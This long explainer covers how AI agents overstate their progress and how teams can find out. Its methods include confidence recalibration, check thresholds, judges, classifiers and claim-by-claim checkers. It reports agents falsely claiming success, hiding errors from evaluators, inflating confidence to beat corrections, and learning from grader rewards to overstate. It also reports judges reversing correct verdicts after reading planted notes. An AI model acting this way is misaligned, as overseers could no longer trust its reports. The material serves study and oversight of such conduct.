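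The tasks would need to be hard enough for each model to fail about half of them. Otherwise a weak model could show a large bias on every type of task just because it fails more often, and the correlation would reflect ability instead of reporting. The researchers would also have to allow for noise, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. If the true biases have a standard deviation of 5 points across models and each measured bias has a standard error of 3.2, a true correlation of 0.7 will appear as about 0.5. Repeating some runs in a second harness, and some as ordinary jobs with no sign of a test, would show whether the biases persist under those conditions.

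## Correcting a report before acting on it

If an agent's bias is reasonably stable on its current work, a team can correct each new report before relying on it. Recalibration replaces the reported value with one computed from the model's track record. Simple methods apply much the same correction to every report, while flexible ones adjust the correction depending on the report and need more checked runs.

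### Subtracting the average error

The simplest method subtracts the estimated bias. If an agent overstates its progress by 15 points on average, a report of 85% becomes 70%. This requires only the runs used to estimate the bias, which in the earlier example numbered 62 for a margin of ±5 points. Subtraction helps on average only if the true bias is larger than the standard error of the estimate, so a team that has measured a bias of 4 points with a standard error of 5 has little reason to correct its agent's reports. Subtraction also doesn't remove noise, so a corrected value of 70% will still be off by about 20 points in a typical run.

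Subtracting the same amount everywhere gives absurd results at the ends of the scale, where a report of 10% becomes −5%. A straight line is a little more flexible:

corrected value = average true progress + slope × (report − average report)

The best slope is the correlation between reported and true progress, multiplied by the standard deviation of true progress and divided by the standard deviation of reported progress. In the earlier example of 40 checked runs, this was 0.6 × 25/15 = 1, so subtracting 15 was already the best linear correction. If the correlation were 0.3, the slope would be 0.5, and a report of 95% would be corrected to 75% instead of 80%. The weaker the correlation, the closer the corrected values should be to average true progress.

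### The logistic curve

Success forecasts are probabilities, and the usual correction for them is Platt scaling, which John Platt published in 1999 for a type of classifier called a support vector machine. For forecasts, it is convenient to work with log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*):

log-odds of corrected value = slope × log-odds of report + shift

Suppose the slope is 0.8 and the shift is −1.2. A stated 90% has odds of 9 to 1 and log-odds of 2.20. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 1.76, and subtracting 1.2 leaves 0.56, which corresponds to a probability of 64%. A stated 60% has log-odds of 0.41, which the same correction changes to −0.88, or 29%.

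| Stated | Corrected | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | −7 points |
| 95% | 76% | −19 points |
| 90% | 64% | −26 points |
| 60% | 29% | −31 points |
| 30% | 13% | −17 points |

The slope below 1 pulls forecasts towards 50%, and the negative shift lowers all of them. A slope of 1 and a shift of 0 would leave the forecasts unchanged. A forecast of exactly 100% has infinite log-odds, so the team has to cap it first, for instance at 99%.

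Software fits the two numbers by finding the values that make the recorded outcomes most probable. With few runs, the fitted curve can be too extreme. If every forecast above 80% happened to succeed and every lower one failed, the curve would jump from 0% to 100%. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2012) describes Platt's remedy, which replaces the outcomes 1 and 0 with less extreme values. With 30 successes and 10 failures, each success counts as 31/32 (0.97) and each failure as 1/12 (0.08).

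Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana also measured how much data the correction needs, using between 32 and 8,192 cases to correct the outputs of decision-tree models on eight classification problems. Even very small sets improved the probabilities. For agents, the recalibration experiment described below produced large improvements with about 80 forecasts per model. A team should probably aim for about 100 runs of different tasks, though a corrected value near the middle of the scale will still have a margin of error of about ±10 points.

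If only one number is fitted because data is scarce, it matters which one. Temperature scaling fits the slope but not the shift. Zhang and colleagues applied it to the probabilities that agents assigned to the words of their last step. On hard science questions, it cut the expected calibration error from 0.424 to 0.139. On Humanity's Last Exam, where agents are right much less often, the error fell only from 0.686 to 0.436, probably because changing the slope alone can move a forecast towards 50% but never past it. For an agent that forecasts 90% and succeeds on 10% of tasks, fitting only the shift would work better.

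### The rising step curve

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher report should never get a lower corrected value. It starts from the success rate at each level of reported confidence and merges neighbouring levels that are in the wrong order. Here is an invented record with ten runs at each level:

| Stated | Successes | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| 70% | 5 of 10 | 45% |
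| 80% | 4 of 10 | 45% |
| 90% | 7 of 10 | 70% |

The runs at 80% did worse than those at 70%, so the method pools them and gives both levels 9/20, or 45%. The corrected values can follow any rising curve, including one for a model whose stated 99% is accurate but whose stated 95% corresponds to a 50% success rate. However, each step depends on few runs, and the correction no longer separates a stated 70% from a stated 80%.

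Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that the logistic curve did better than the step curve with fewer than about 2,000 cases. *Probability calibration*, a guide for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, says the step curve does as well or better above roughly 1,000 cases. Few teams will have that many checked agent runs, so the logistic curve is usually the better choice.

The step curve can appear to need much less data when a model is extremely overconfident. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, applied it to the confidence that gpt-oss-120b stated in its answers to factual questions. The calibration error fell from 64.2% to 23.9% with 10 checked answers, 13.7% with 25 and 6.3% with 50, and was still 6.0% with 1,000. But the model was right on only about 12% of the questions, so most of the gain came from lowering nearly every value. The researchers also scored how useful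 the confidence was for deciding when to accept an answer, on a scale where accepting none scores zero. The correction raised this score from −0.66 to 0.00, so relying on the confidence no longer did harm but was no better than ignoring every answer.

### When to check

Suppose a check costs 1 and an unnoticed failure costs 5, in hours or any other unit. If a run has a probability *p* of having succeeded, accepting it unchecked costs 5 × (1 − *p*) on average. That is more than the cost of a check when *p* is below 80%, so the team should check whenever the corrected confidence is below 80%. In general:

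threshold = 1 − cost of a check / cost of an unnoticed failure

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that no other threshold minimises the average loss when the probabilities are accurate, and shows that a constant bias in either direction raises that loss. If a team applies the 80% threshold to forecasts that are 15 points too high, it will check only runs with a true probability below 65%. If the forecasts are 15 points too low, it will check even runs with a true probability of 90%, accepting a loss of 1 each time to avoid an average loss of 0.5.

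The logistic curve above corrects a stated 90% to 64%, which is below the 80% threshold, so accepting the report would lead to an average loss of 1.8. A stated 96% corrects to 80%. The team can therefore tell its staff to check every report with a stated value below 96%, without correcting each one.

The threshold should rise with the stakes. The team should check everything below 98% if a failure costs 50, but only what falls below 50% if it costs 2. Imperfect checks lower the threshold. If 10% of results are still wrong after a check, the threshold in the earlier example falls from 80% to 70%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) works out this adjustment for documents read by software.

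Putting this rule in the harness is better than letting the agent decide when to ask for a check. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models predictions of known reliability and estimated the reliability at which each model was as likely to go ahead as to consult a human. This threshold was between 53% and 56% for two models and above 90% for four others. Telling Qwen3.5-9B that a wrong decision cost four times as much as asking raised its share of correct choices only from 62.0% to 63.9% when it did not reason at length first. The gain was larger when it did.

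Correction doesn't help every decision. The logistic curve keeps reports in the same order as long as its slope is positive, so a team that always checks the 20 least confident reports will choose the same 20 with or without correction. The team needs correction when it uses a confidence threshold to decide, or when it compares reports from models with different biases.

### The same claim on easy and hard tasks

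Many agents give no percentage and just say that they are done. Suppose an agent always claims success when it succeeds, and also does so in 60% of its failures. The table shows 100 easier tasks, of which it completes 70, and 100 harder ones, of which it completes 30:

| | Easier tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Successes reported as done | 70 | 30 |
| Failures reported as done | 18 | 42 |
| Failures reported as failures | 12 | 28 |
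| Share of "done" claims that are right | 70/88 = 80% | 30/72 = 42% |

The agent reports the same way on both sets, but a user should trust its claim of success much more on the easier tasks. The claim multiplies the odds that the agent succeeded by 1/0.6, or 1.67. This raises the odds from 7:3 to about 3.9:1 on the easier tasks, but only from 3:7 to about 0.7:1 on the harder ones, where failure is still more likely than success.

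With the costs above, the team can accept a claim unchecked only if the agent succeeds on more than about 71% of such tasks. It can estimate that success rate from the agent's claims by applying the correction for imperfect tests, with the agent as the test. If the agent claims success on 72% of a new batch, the estimated success rate is (0.72 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 30%. This estimate is fragile, since an error of 4 percentage points in the share of claims would shift it by 10 points. It also assumes that the agent still claims success in 60% of its failures. In the app tasks that Advani studied, agents made false claims in a somewhat smaller share of their failures on the hardest tasks. If the figure for the harder tasks here were 45%, a claim would be right 49% of the time, still far below the threshold.

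Percentages need a similar adjustment. Suppose the team fitted its logistic curve on tasks with a 50% success rate, and the agent's new tasks have a 30% success rate. The log-odds of success have fallen by 0.85, so the team can subtract 0.85 from the shift, which lowers the corrected value of a stated 90% from 64% to 43%. This adjustment is exact only if the agent's forecasts are distributed as before among its successes and among its failures. Agents usually lower their forecasts somewhat on harder tasks, so the adjustment may overcorrect, but it's a reasonable start until the team has checked some of the new runs.

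A team may also need separate corrections for different types of task, because opposite biases can cancel out in the average. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred from GPT-5-mini's choices that it estimated its own accuracy at 80% on average, close to the true 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on loan decisions and overestimated it by up to 27 points on spotting toxic comments. Subtracting the average error of 2 points would have corrected neither bias. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) proposes fitting separate logistic curves to groups of similar cases. A team with 100 checked runs has too little data to fit curves for many groups, but it could fit one slope for all the runs and a separate shift for easy and hard tasks.

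### Recalibrating the household agents

Yang and colleagues tested the logistic curve on their agents in simulated homes. The agents attached a confidence to each of five kinds of report, and the researchers fitted a slope and a shift for every combination of model and kind of report. They fitted each curve on four fifths of the 100 tasks and tested it on the rest, so no run appeared on both sides. The table gives the expected calibration error in percent before and after correction:

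| Model | Forecast before the work | Forecast during the work | Current progress | Effect of the last action | Review after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 35.3 → 7.6 | 34.8 → 5.6 | 16.2 → 7.4 | 27.9 → 7.0 | 27.0 → 9.2 |
| gpt-6.1-terra | 14.4 → 8.3 | 9.2 → 5.0 | 4.6 → 4.1 | 5.6 → 2.3 | 13.7 → 11.1 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 34.5 → 8.5 | 27.1 → 4.7 | 7.0 → 4.4 | 9.1 → 4.2 | 19.0 → 12.0 |
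| claude-haiku-5-5 | 26.1 → 12.9 | 15.4 → 5.6 | 8.8 → 6.5 | 9.2 → 3.8 | 9.2 → 9.2 |
| claude-sonnet-5-5 | 33.6 → 8.6 | 18.7 → 8.1 | 11.6 → 9.3 | 11.1 → 3.8 | 13.0 → 8.6 |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 49.2 → 7.3 | 44.5 → 7.4 | 16.0 → 3.7 | 20.4 → 0.03 | 33.1 → 9.6 |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 55.2 → 13.4 | 43.5 → 8.4 | 22.8 → 6.5 | 30.3 → 6.5 | 35.4 → 13.9 |
| mimo-v2.6-pro | 40.1 → 10.1 | 33.0 → 4.0 | 9.0 → 6.5 | 11.5 → 2.6 | 22.1 → 12.5 |
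| Average | 36.0 → 9.6 | 28.3 → 6.1 | 12.0 → 6.1 | 15.6 → 3.8 | 21.6 → 10.8 |

The error fell for all eight models and every kind of report, though for claude-haiku-5-5's reviews it fell by only 0.05 points. It fell most for forecasts, where the models had been most overconfident. Forecasts before the work and reviews after it still had the largest errors, partly because each model gave only one of each per task. With 100 reports spread evenly over five groups and a success rate near 40%, chance alone would produce a measured error of about 9 points, even if the correction were perfect.

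### When the calibration error is almost zero

The lowest error in the table, 0.03% for Gemini's reports on its last action, is the least useful result because Gemini's confidence hardly separated right reports from wrong ones (AUROC 0.53 over all runs and 0.50 within a run). After correction, all the confidence values fell into the same one of the ten groups used to compute the error, and their average almost exactly matched the share of reports that were right. Testing on held-out fifths makes such a match nearly automatic, because the averages from the five fits balance out.

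*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) shows that a constant report equal to overall accuracy has zero calibration error, like the constant 60% forecast in the earlier example. A threshold on such reports can only select every run or none.

By contrast, gpt-6-luna's forecasts before the work had an AUROC of 0.87, so its corrected values are roughly accurate and useful for choosing which runs to check. A team should always look at the AUROC alongside the calibration error, because filtering by confidence can discard many correct answers even when discrimination is fairly typical. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) found that cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by rejecting low-confidence answers meant discarding 52% of the correct ones.

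Kaddour and colleagues obtained a similar result with coding agents. They applied Platt scaling to the ordinary forecasts GPT-5.2-Codex made after the work, and compared the result with its forecasts under a prompt that asked it to look for bugs. The rescaled forecasts had an expected calibration error of 0.01, against 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. But they separated good patches from bad ones no better than before. The AUROC stayed at 0.58 because a rising logistic curve doesn't change the order of the forecasts.

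The 0.01 is also too good to expect on new work. With a true success rate of 35%, the rate in another 100 tasks would differ from 35% by about 4 points on average by chance. Since the forecasts carry so little information, most corrected values would lie near 35%, far below the 80% threshold. A user relying on them would therefore check every patch, which is still better than accepting patches because the average forecast was 73%. For Gemini and Claude, whose bug-finding forecasts may discriminate better than their ordinary ones, it makes sense to use the bug-finding prompt and then recalibrate its forecasts.

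### Corrections that go stale

A correction is based on a model's past behavior, so updating the model can make it wrong even when the quality of the model's work doesn't visibly drop. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, studied this in small language models that they trained on one classification task after another. They used each model's probabilities to list likely answers, choosing a cutoff so that the list would contain the right answer 90% of the time. In the worst case, the share of lists containing the right answer fell from 92% to 61%, while the model's accuracy stayed within three points of its starting level. A team that monitors only its agent's success rate could miss a similar change in the agent's reports.

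In the same experiments, the old cutoff lost 33.1 points of coverage on the most varied sequence of tasks. Choosing a new cutoff for each task from 200 held-out examples reduced the loss to 1.8 points, compared with 5.6 for a single new cutoff on all tasks and 12.8 for one based only on the latest task. These results favour refitting the cutoff for each type of task, though they come from classification tasks and the figures may not carry over to agents' reports.

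Sometimes the bias changes too quickly for a refit to keep up. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) tested models that predict clicks on advertisements. In one test, the models predicted too few clicks on a Sunday and Monday and too many by Wednesday. Refitting on recent data usually helped when the predictions were far off, but it sometimes made them worse, so a team should not refit after every bad day.

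To detect such changes, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of cases with known answers, rerunning it after every change of model or settings, and pausing or reverting if reliability drops. For agents, this set would be a few dozen tasks with trusted checks. The team still needs to check ordinary runs at random, because a fixed set can't show that users have started to assign harder work. If the team has too few new results to refit the whole curve, it can keep the old slope and update only the shift.

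### Agents that learn to offset the correction

Suppose a developer rewards an agent during training for high corrected confidence. The curve used here corrects a stated 90% to 64%, but the agent can get a corrected 90% by stating 98.6%. If the developer refits the curve, the agent can raise its reports again. Eventually it states 99.9% on every run, and no correction can recover the information about which runs failed.

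If the team corrects reports only after the agent has produced them, the agent can't adapt to the corrected scores, because it is not being trained and never sees them. The risk arises when corrected scores enter the training reward or the agent can read them in its instructions or memory, so the simplest protection is to keep them out of all three.

Rewarding accuracy instead of high confidence also removes the incentive to inflate without limit. Under the Brier score, for example, an agent that believes it has an 80% chance of success does best on average when the scored value is 80%. If the developer scores the corrected value, the agent does best by stating 96%, which the correction curve turns back into 80%. The corrected value is then right, but the original report will mislead anyone who reads it. If the developer scores the agent's own statement instead, the agent does best by stating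 80%.

After each new round of training, the team should compare the average stated confidence and the AUROC with their earlier values on the same fixed tasks. If confidence has risen but the success rate has not, the old curve is out of date. If the AUROC has also fallen, refitting the curve will not be enough, and the team will have to check more runs themselves.

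## Finding the individual reports that are false

Recalibration makes reports accurate on average, but it doesn't identify which ones are false. In the retail runs that Advani studied, about 12% of success claims were false, so recalibration would turn every "done" into a roughly 88% chance of success, whether or not the task had succeeded.

Suppose an airline's AI agent says it has refunded $686 to a customer's card, but the airline's database has no record of a refund. A language model judge could read the conversation and estimate whether the agent succeeded. A small classifier trained on past runs could score the conversation by its wording. A checker could compare each claim in the report with the transcript. The team running the agent could also query the database, which is the most reliable option if they have access and know what the database should contain.

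### Judges compared with simple classifiers

Advani tested judges and classifiers on two benchmarks, tau2-bench and AppWorld. The tau2-bench runs are customer-service tasks, and the benchmark determines success from the final state of a database. A failed run counted as a false success if its closing message contained wording such as "successfully" and no admission such as "I cannot". The AppWorld labels use the status that agents recorded, so they don't depend on wording. Advani kept 1,879 failed AppWorld runs from the two agent designs that sometimes admitted failure, and agents had recorded "success" in 1,425 of them (75.8%). The share ranged from 67% for LLaMA-3 to 89% for DeepSeekCoder. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which had the highest false-success rate on tau2-bench, reasons at length before it answers, but in that reasoning it tended to explain why an action should have worked without checking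 whether it had.

Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged a sample of tau2-bench runs under five prompts. The best AUROC for separating false successes from real ones was 0.64. Giving the judge the benchmark's own specification, including the actions the agent should have taken, did not raise it.

The simplest classifier learns a weight for each word and pair of words. It had an AUROC of 0.85 on tasks that were not in its training data. A version built from decision trees reached 0.83, as did a fine-tuned neural network with 184 million parameters.

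Part of this lead may come from the mix of runs. Telecom tasks made up 3,608 of the 8,146 successful runs but only 15 of the 616 false successes. Rating every telecom run as less likely to be a false success than every airline or retail run, without reading any of them, would give an AUROC of about 0.71. This difference could help the judges less because Advani balanced the judges' sample across the three services.

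On AppWorld, the decision-tree classifier reached 0.95 and the best judge 0.54, but these figures matter less in practice because they measure how well each method separates false successes from admitted failures, which the recorded status already does perfectly. The judges also saw only a list of the calls the agent had made, not what the calls returned, so they had little evidence.

### Why confident wording misled the judges

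On tau2-bench, three of the judges rated runs with confident closing language as 27 to 36 percentage points more likely to be complete than runs with an admission of failure, regardless of the real outcome. A judge should give weight to an admission, because it is good evidence of failure. But it should not treat the absence of an admission as evidence of success, because false and true reports of success end in much the same words.

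Wording is only part of the explanation. When Advani removed the closing message, Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.64, which is still poor. The rest of the conversation can look normal too, because a refund to the wrong card produces the same kind of tool result as a refund to the right one.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found a similar weakness on an earlier version of the benchmark. The judge, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, labeled 99% of runs as failures, and its stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.43. Counting the agent's steps gave an AUROC of 0.72, because failed runs tended to be longer. Step count reached only 0.59 on retail tasks alone, so it isn't a dependable monitor either, but any judge a team pays for should at least beat it.

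### Spending a review budget

A classifier is more useful for choosing which runs to check than for deciding which reports are false. The table applies Advani's results to 1,000 runs, of which about 70 are false successes:

| Runs flagged and checked | False successes found | Missed | Yield of the additional checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36 | 34 | 72% |
| 100 | 50 | 20 | 28% |
| 200 | 62 | 8 | 12% |

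With 10% of runs flagged, the classifier catches 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags are wrong. Checking another 100 runs finds only 12 more false successes. If an unnoticed failure is five times as bad as having to do a check, as in the earlier example, a check is worthwhile when it has more than a 20% chance of finding a failure, so the team should stop checking after about 100 runs.

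Advani reports that the best judge caught only 13% of false successes when it flagged the same share of runs as the classifier, but this figure isn't comparable with the classifier's. The published recall and precision imply that about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test were false successes, compared with about 45% in the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can catch only 22% of the false successes.

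Comparing the AUROCs is fairer, though rougher. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread and 7% of runs are false successes, a judge with an AUROC of 0.64 would catch about 21% of the false successes by flagging 10% of runs. A classifier with an AUROC of 0.83 would catch about 46%. Catching 72% would require an AUROC of about 0.94, which the classifier scored when the same tasks could appear in both its training and test data. A team whose agent keeps getting new tasks would probably catch closer to 46%.

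The classifier also depends on the vocabulary of its domain. The word-based version had an average AUROC of 0.69 when trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse. Adding 50 labelled examples per class from the new domain raised this to 0.79, and adding 100 raised it to 0.83. The decision-tree version got worse with the same examples, so the simpler word-based version is the better choice here. Collecting the labels takes a lot of work. If 12% of success claims are false, finding 50 false ones in a random sample requires checking about 420 claims, and finding 100 requires checking about 850.

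### Judges that can see the result

The judges in Advani's study were mostly models from 2024 and 2025, and they could only read. Newer judges have done much better on other tasks. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compared judges on runs by web agents. GPT-5.6, a Claude Opus model and a small model designed for quick decisions all had AUROCs of about 0.92. These judges also saw the text of the final web page, which often shows whether the task succeeded, so the improvement may come as much from this evidence as from the models. The judges were still poor at noticing side effects, such as an unwanted change the agent made along the way.

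*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two explanations by testing the same model as a judge with and without tools. Its 516 runs covered web research, files, databases and office software. With tools, the judge could open the files, query the database or search the web before giving its verdict. This raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 59 to 72 for GPT-5-mini and from 64 to 77 for DeepSeek-V3.2. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a judge that passes everything scores 67 if half of the runs are successes.

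*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents a stronger checker called SAURON. One model searches the final state and the transcript with small queries. It must cite the source of each finding, and separate checks then compare the finding with that source. A verdict counts only if the confirmed findings support it.

They tested it on 637 pairs of personal-assistant runs. In each pair, one run was clean and the other contained a fault that the researchers had inserted, such as a fabricated claim. All the checkers used GPT-5.6 Sol:

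| Checker | Evidence available | Faults caught | False alarms | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | Final response | 51% | 68% | $0.02 |
| Autorubric | Final response and full transcript | 84% | 13% | $0.26 |
| Gandalf | Final state | 52% | 43% | $0.67 |
| Gandalf | Final state and full transcript | 74% | 7% | $0.99 |
| SAURON | Queries to the final state and transcript | 97% | 2% | $0.21 |

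A judge that read only the final response flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones. Reading the full transcript helped a great deal, except when an agent's attempt to save a change had silently failed. In those cases, the transcript shows the agent taking the right action, and only the final state shows that the action had no effect. On these faults, Autorubric with the transcript still flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones, while SAURON separated them perfectly.

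If SAURON kept these rates on 1,000 runs with 70 false successes, it would flag about 87 runs, 68 of them correctly, at a cost of about $210. That would be much better than the classifier, but natural failures may be harder to spot than inserted ones. Sanayei and colleagues report that when SAURON had only the transcripts from a collection of real agent errors, it located 73% of the annotated errors in assistant tasks and 43% in coding tasks.

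A checker can also decline to decide when the evidence is unclear. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes one that inspects the live application after an agent has used it. Compared with a judge that looks at screenshots, it wrongly passed fewer failed runs:

| Type of software | Failed runs passed by the screenshot judge | Failed runs passed by VeriCUA | Runs without a verdict from VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|---|
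| Phone apps | 15.4% | 7.7% | 18% |
| Desktop programs | 27.9% | 13.9% | 22% |
| Scientific software | 24.8% | 5.4% | 30% |

The undecided runs count as failures in these figures, which accounts for some of the reduction. A team would have to check those runs itself, so it should include them when planning how much to review.

### Judges that find the evidence and ignore it

A judge can gather the right evidence and still give the wrong verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave judges with tools a false note stating that an expert had already reviewed the run and contradicting the judge's usual verdict. Across four judges and five sets of tasks, the judges reversed up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct. In one case, the judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database, then failed the run because the expert had supposedly found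 a problem.

In 67–75% of these reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, stated the correct conclusion and then deferred to the note. More investigation did not prevent reversals, which were more common in runs where the judges had taken more steps. Even when the note's writer admitted to only skimming the run, the note changed about one in ten correct verdicts.

When a team combines methods, a judge told that a classifier flagged a run may simply repeat the classifier's verdict, and the two results will no longer be independent. The team should leave flags and earlier verdicts out of the judge's instructions. It can still tell the judge what to look at, since Brown and colleagues found that asking a judge to check for a problem influenced it much less than asserting that the problem existed.

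An agent's own report could have a similar effect, although the experiment did not test this. Notes claiming success generally overturned fewer verdicts than notes claiming failure, but on SWE-bench Verified they overturned more. For coding work in particular, it seems sensible to have the judge examine the result before reading the agent's summary.

### Signals inside the model

Teams that run an open-weight model can also monitor its activations, the numbers it computes internally. Naagarajan and Streif recorded these at each step of successful runs and scored new runs by how far they departed from the usual pattern. This gave an AUROC of 0.79 without any labelled failures, compared with 0.55 for a similar method based on the text of the runs. For failures in which no tool had returned an error, the AUROC for activations fell to 0.62, so the method is weakest on the failures that are hardest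 to notice in other ways.

*MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier on activations to detect false reports directly. It used Guo and colleagues' tasks with broken tools and missing files, along with similar tasks that the agent could complete. Across three small open-weight models, the classifier's AUROC was on average 0.086 higher than the best language-model judge's. The classifier can also be used during a run. When it estimated a high risk of a false report, the software prompted the agent to review its evidence before continuing or reporting, which reduced false reports by 40.6% on average. To train such a classifier, a team would need labelled false reports from its own model and access to that model's activations.

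### Checking coding reports claim by claim

The methods so far mostly give one verdict for the whole run, but a report on a successful run can still contain false claims. Yang and colleagues sorted the 339 claims that coding agents had withdrawn or corrected after a challenge into four categories, and a claim could belong to more than one:

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent reported "Done" after pushing its work to the wrong repository |
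| Misreported observation | 13.3% | An agent added four to-do files to six existing ones and reported a total of 14 |
| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | An agent named one component as the cause of silent audio without isolating it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent said its fix was in a pull request that had merged an hour before the fix existed |

Many of these claims accompanied real work. The agent that pushed to the wrong repository had merged the changes correctly and passed 225 tests. Another agent tested a plug-in with a stand-in for the real program, saw it start in 19 milliseconds and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. Both reports would pass a check that only confirms the tests ran, so the checker also has to judge whether the evidence covers what the agent claimed.

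The category shares include only errors that users noticed. Wrong explanations may be more common than the table shows, since a user is more likely to notice a plug-in that hangs than a wrong explanation of why it hung.

The burden on users varied widely. Half of the cases took three or fewer further messages from the user and under six minutes of recorded agent time, but the slowest tenth took at least 32 minutes. About 40% of the users' messages in these cases expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18% in other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was probably with the faulty software rather than the report.

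Yang and colleagues then built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to split a report into claims and compare each with the earlier record. The four categories guide what it looks for. They compared it with the same model given the same record and a single question, whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports:

| | FaithDetector | Single question |
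|---|---|---|
| False or unsupported claims flagged | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Flags that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |

These rates imply that about 480 of the claims were false or unsupported. FaithDetector flagged about 420 of them and raised about 42 false alarms, while the single question found about 290 and raised 78 false alarms. One agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the list had a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged this error, which the single question missed. In one of its false alarms, FaithDetector flagged a claim about a file because the agent had not confirmed that the file existed, although a successful installation normally creates it.

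The comparison doesn't show that the categories caused the improvement, because FaithDetector also had a more detailed procedure, and a better question might have closed part of the gap. The researchers acknowledge that their labels may share errors with the detector, in which case its real accuracy would be lower. The result is still a good reason to ask a judge about specific claims rather than whether a report looks right. Of the 162 coding reports in which the researchers found a false or unsupported claim, 100 contained more than one, so a reviewer who finds a false claim should check the rest.

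### Linking claims to their evidence

A flag is more useful if the reviewer can quickly see what it is based on. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that turns the record of a coding agent's session into a graph. The graph keeps the original messages, commands and results, groups them into pieces of work, and adds links showing which action produced a file, which test checked it and which evidence supports a claim. A reviewer can start from a claim in the final report and follow the links back to the original record.

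In one example, an agent added a function for finding routes through a network, and the first version passed its tests. The agent then noticed that the function did not handle missing nodes properly, fixed this, and ran a new test. The final report mentioned only one passing test run, but the graph showed which tests covered the original function and which covered the fix. A reviewer needs this information to catch claims that go further than their evidence.

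Kim and colleagues demonstrated the tool on two sessions and did not measure whether it helps reviewers find more false claims or saves them time. The tool copies the original record exactly, but a language model decides how to group the entries and which links to draw, and it can get these wrong. Reviewers can therefore use a link from a claim to a test to decide where to look, but they still have to open the test result to see whether it supports the claim.

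## Why training can teach agents to overstate

How to prevent false reports depends on why the agent makes them, though a checker can catch one without knowing the cause. Suppose an agent opens 14 of 20 supplier contracts and reports reading all 20. It may have misjudged its own work, for instance by losing track of which files it had opened. It may have learned in training that reports of complete work score higher than admissions of unfinished work, even when the reports are false. Or its training may have included so few unfinished runs that it never learned to connect the claim with the state of the work, and it reports reading every contract because the runs it trained on usually ended with that kind of report.

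The remedy for overstatement depends on its cause. An agent that misjudges its work needs better evidence, such as a list of the files it opened. If the grading rewarded false claims, the developer has to change the grading. If the training data lacked unfinished runs, the developer has to add some. The same agent can have more than one of these problems.

### How a reward can favour false claims

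In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task several times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the attempts that scored above average more likely. Suppose an agent fails all eight attempts at a task, claiming success in four and admitting failure in the other four. The grader gives 1 point for work it judges finished and 0 for anything else, and it accepts 40% of the false claims. The false claims score 0.4 on average and the admissions score 0, so training makes claims of success more likely until, after enough rounds, the admissions disappear.

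A penalty can prevent this. If the grader misses a share *m* of false claims, deducts *c* points for each one it catches and gives *a* points for an admission, a false claim pays better when:

*m* − (1 − *m*)*c* > *a*

If the grader misses 40% of failures (*m* = 0.4), a false claim of success earns 1 point when missed and loses 1 point when caught (*c* = 1). Its average reward is −0.2, so the agent does better by admitting failure, which earns 0 (*a* = 0). If the grader misses 60% of failures, the average reward for a false claim rises to +0.2, and the agent does better by making it. False claims should therefore be most common on tasks that are hard to check.

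Training can teach an agent to overstate its progress without the agent intending to deceive anyone. It can also teach the agent to misjudge its work, because an agent that skips the final test never sees a failure it would have to report.

### Evaluators who see only part of the work

*When your AIs deceive you* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem mathematically for human evaluators. The evaluator sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest and scores the run accordingly. Training then maximises what the evaluator believes the work is worth, which may differ from its true value.

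They prove that if the resulting agent is not the best possible, it must differ from the best one in at least one of two ways. It may make the evaluator overestimate its work more, which they call deceptive inflation, or it may sacrifice real value to make the evaluator underestimate its work less, which they call overjustification.

An invented example shows both. Three agents install software, and each succeeds 60% of the time. Two show errors in their logs, and the third hides them. One of the two that show errors also spends effort worth 0.1 on proving each success beyond doubt. A success is worth 1, a failure the user knows about is worth 0, and a hidden failure is worth −1 because the user builds on it. The evaluator believes that 90% of logs without errors come from successful installations, and so values such a log at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

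| Agent | True average value | Average value according to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Shows errors | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Shows errors and proves each success | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Hides errors | 0.20 | 0.80 |

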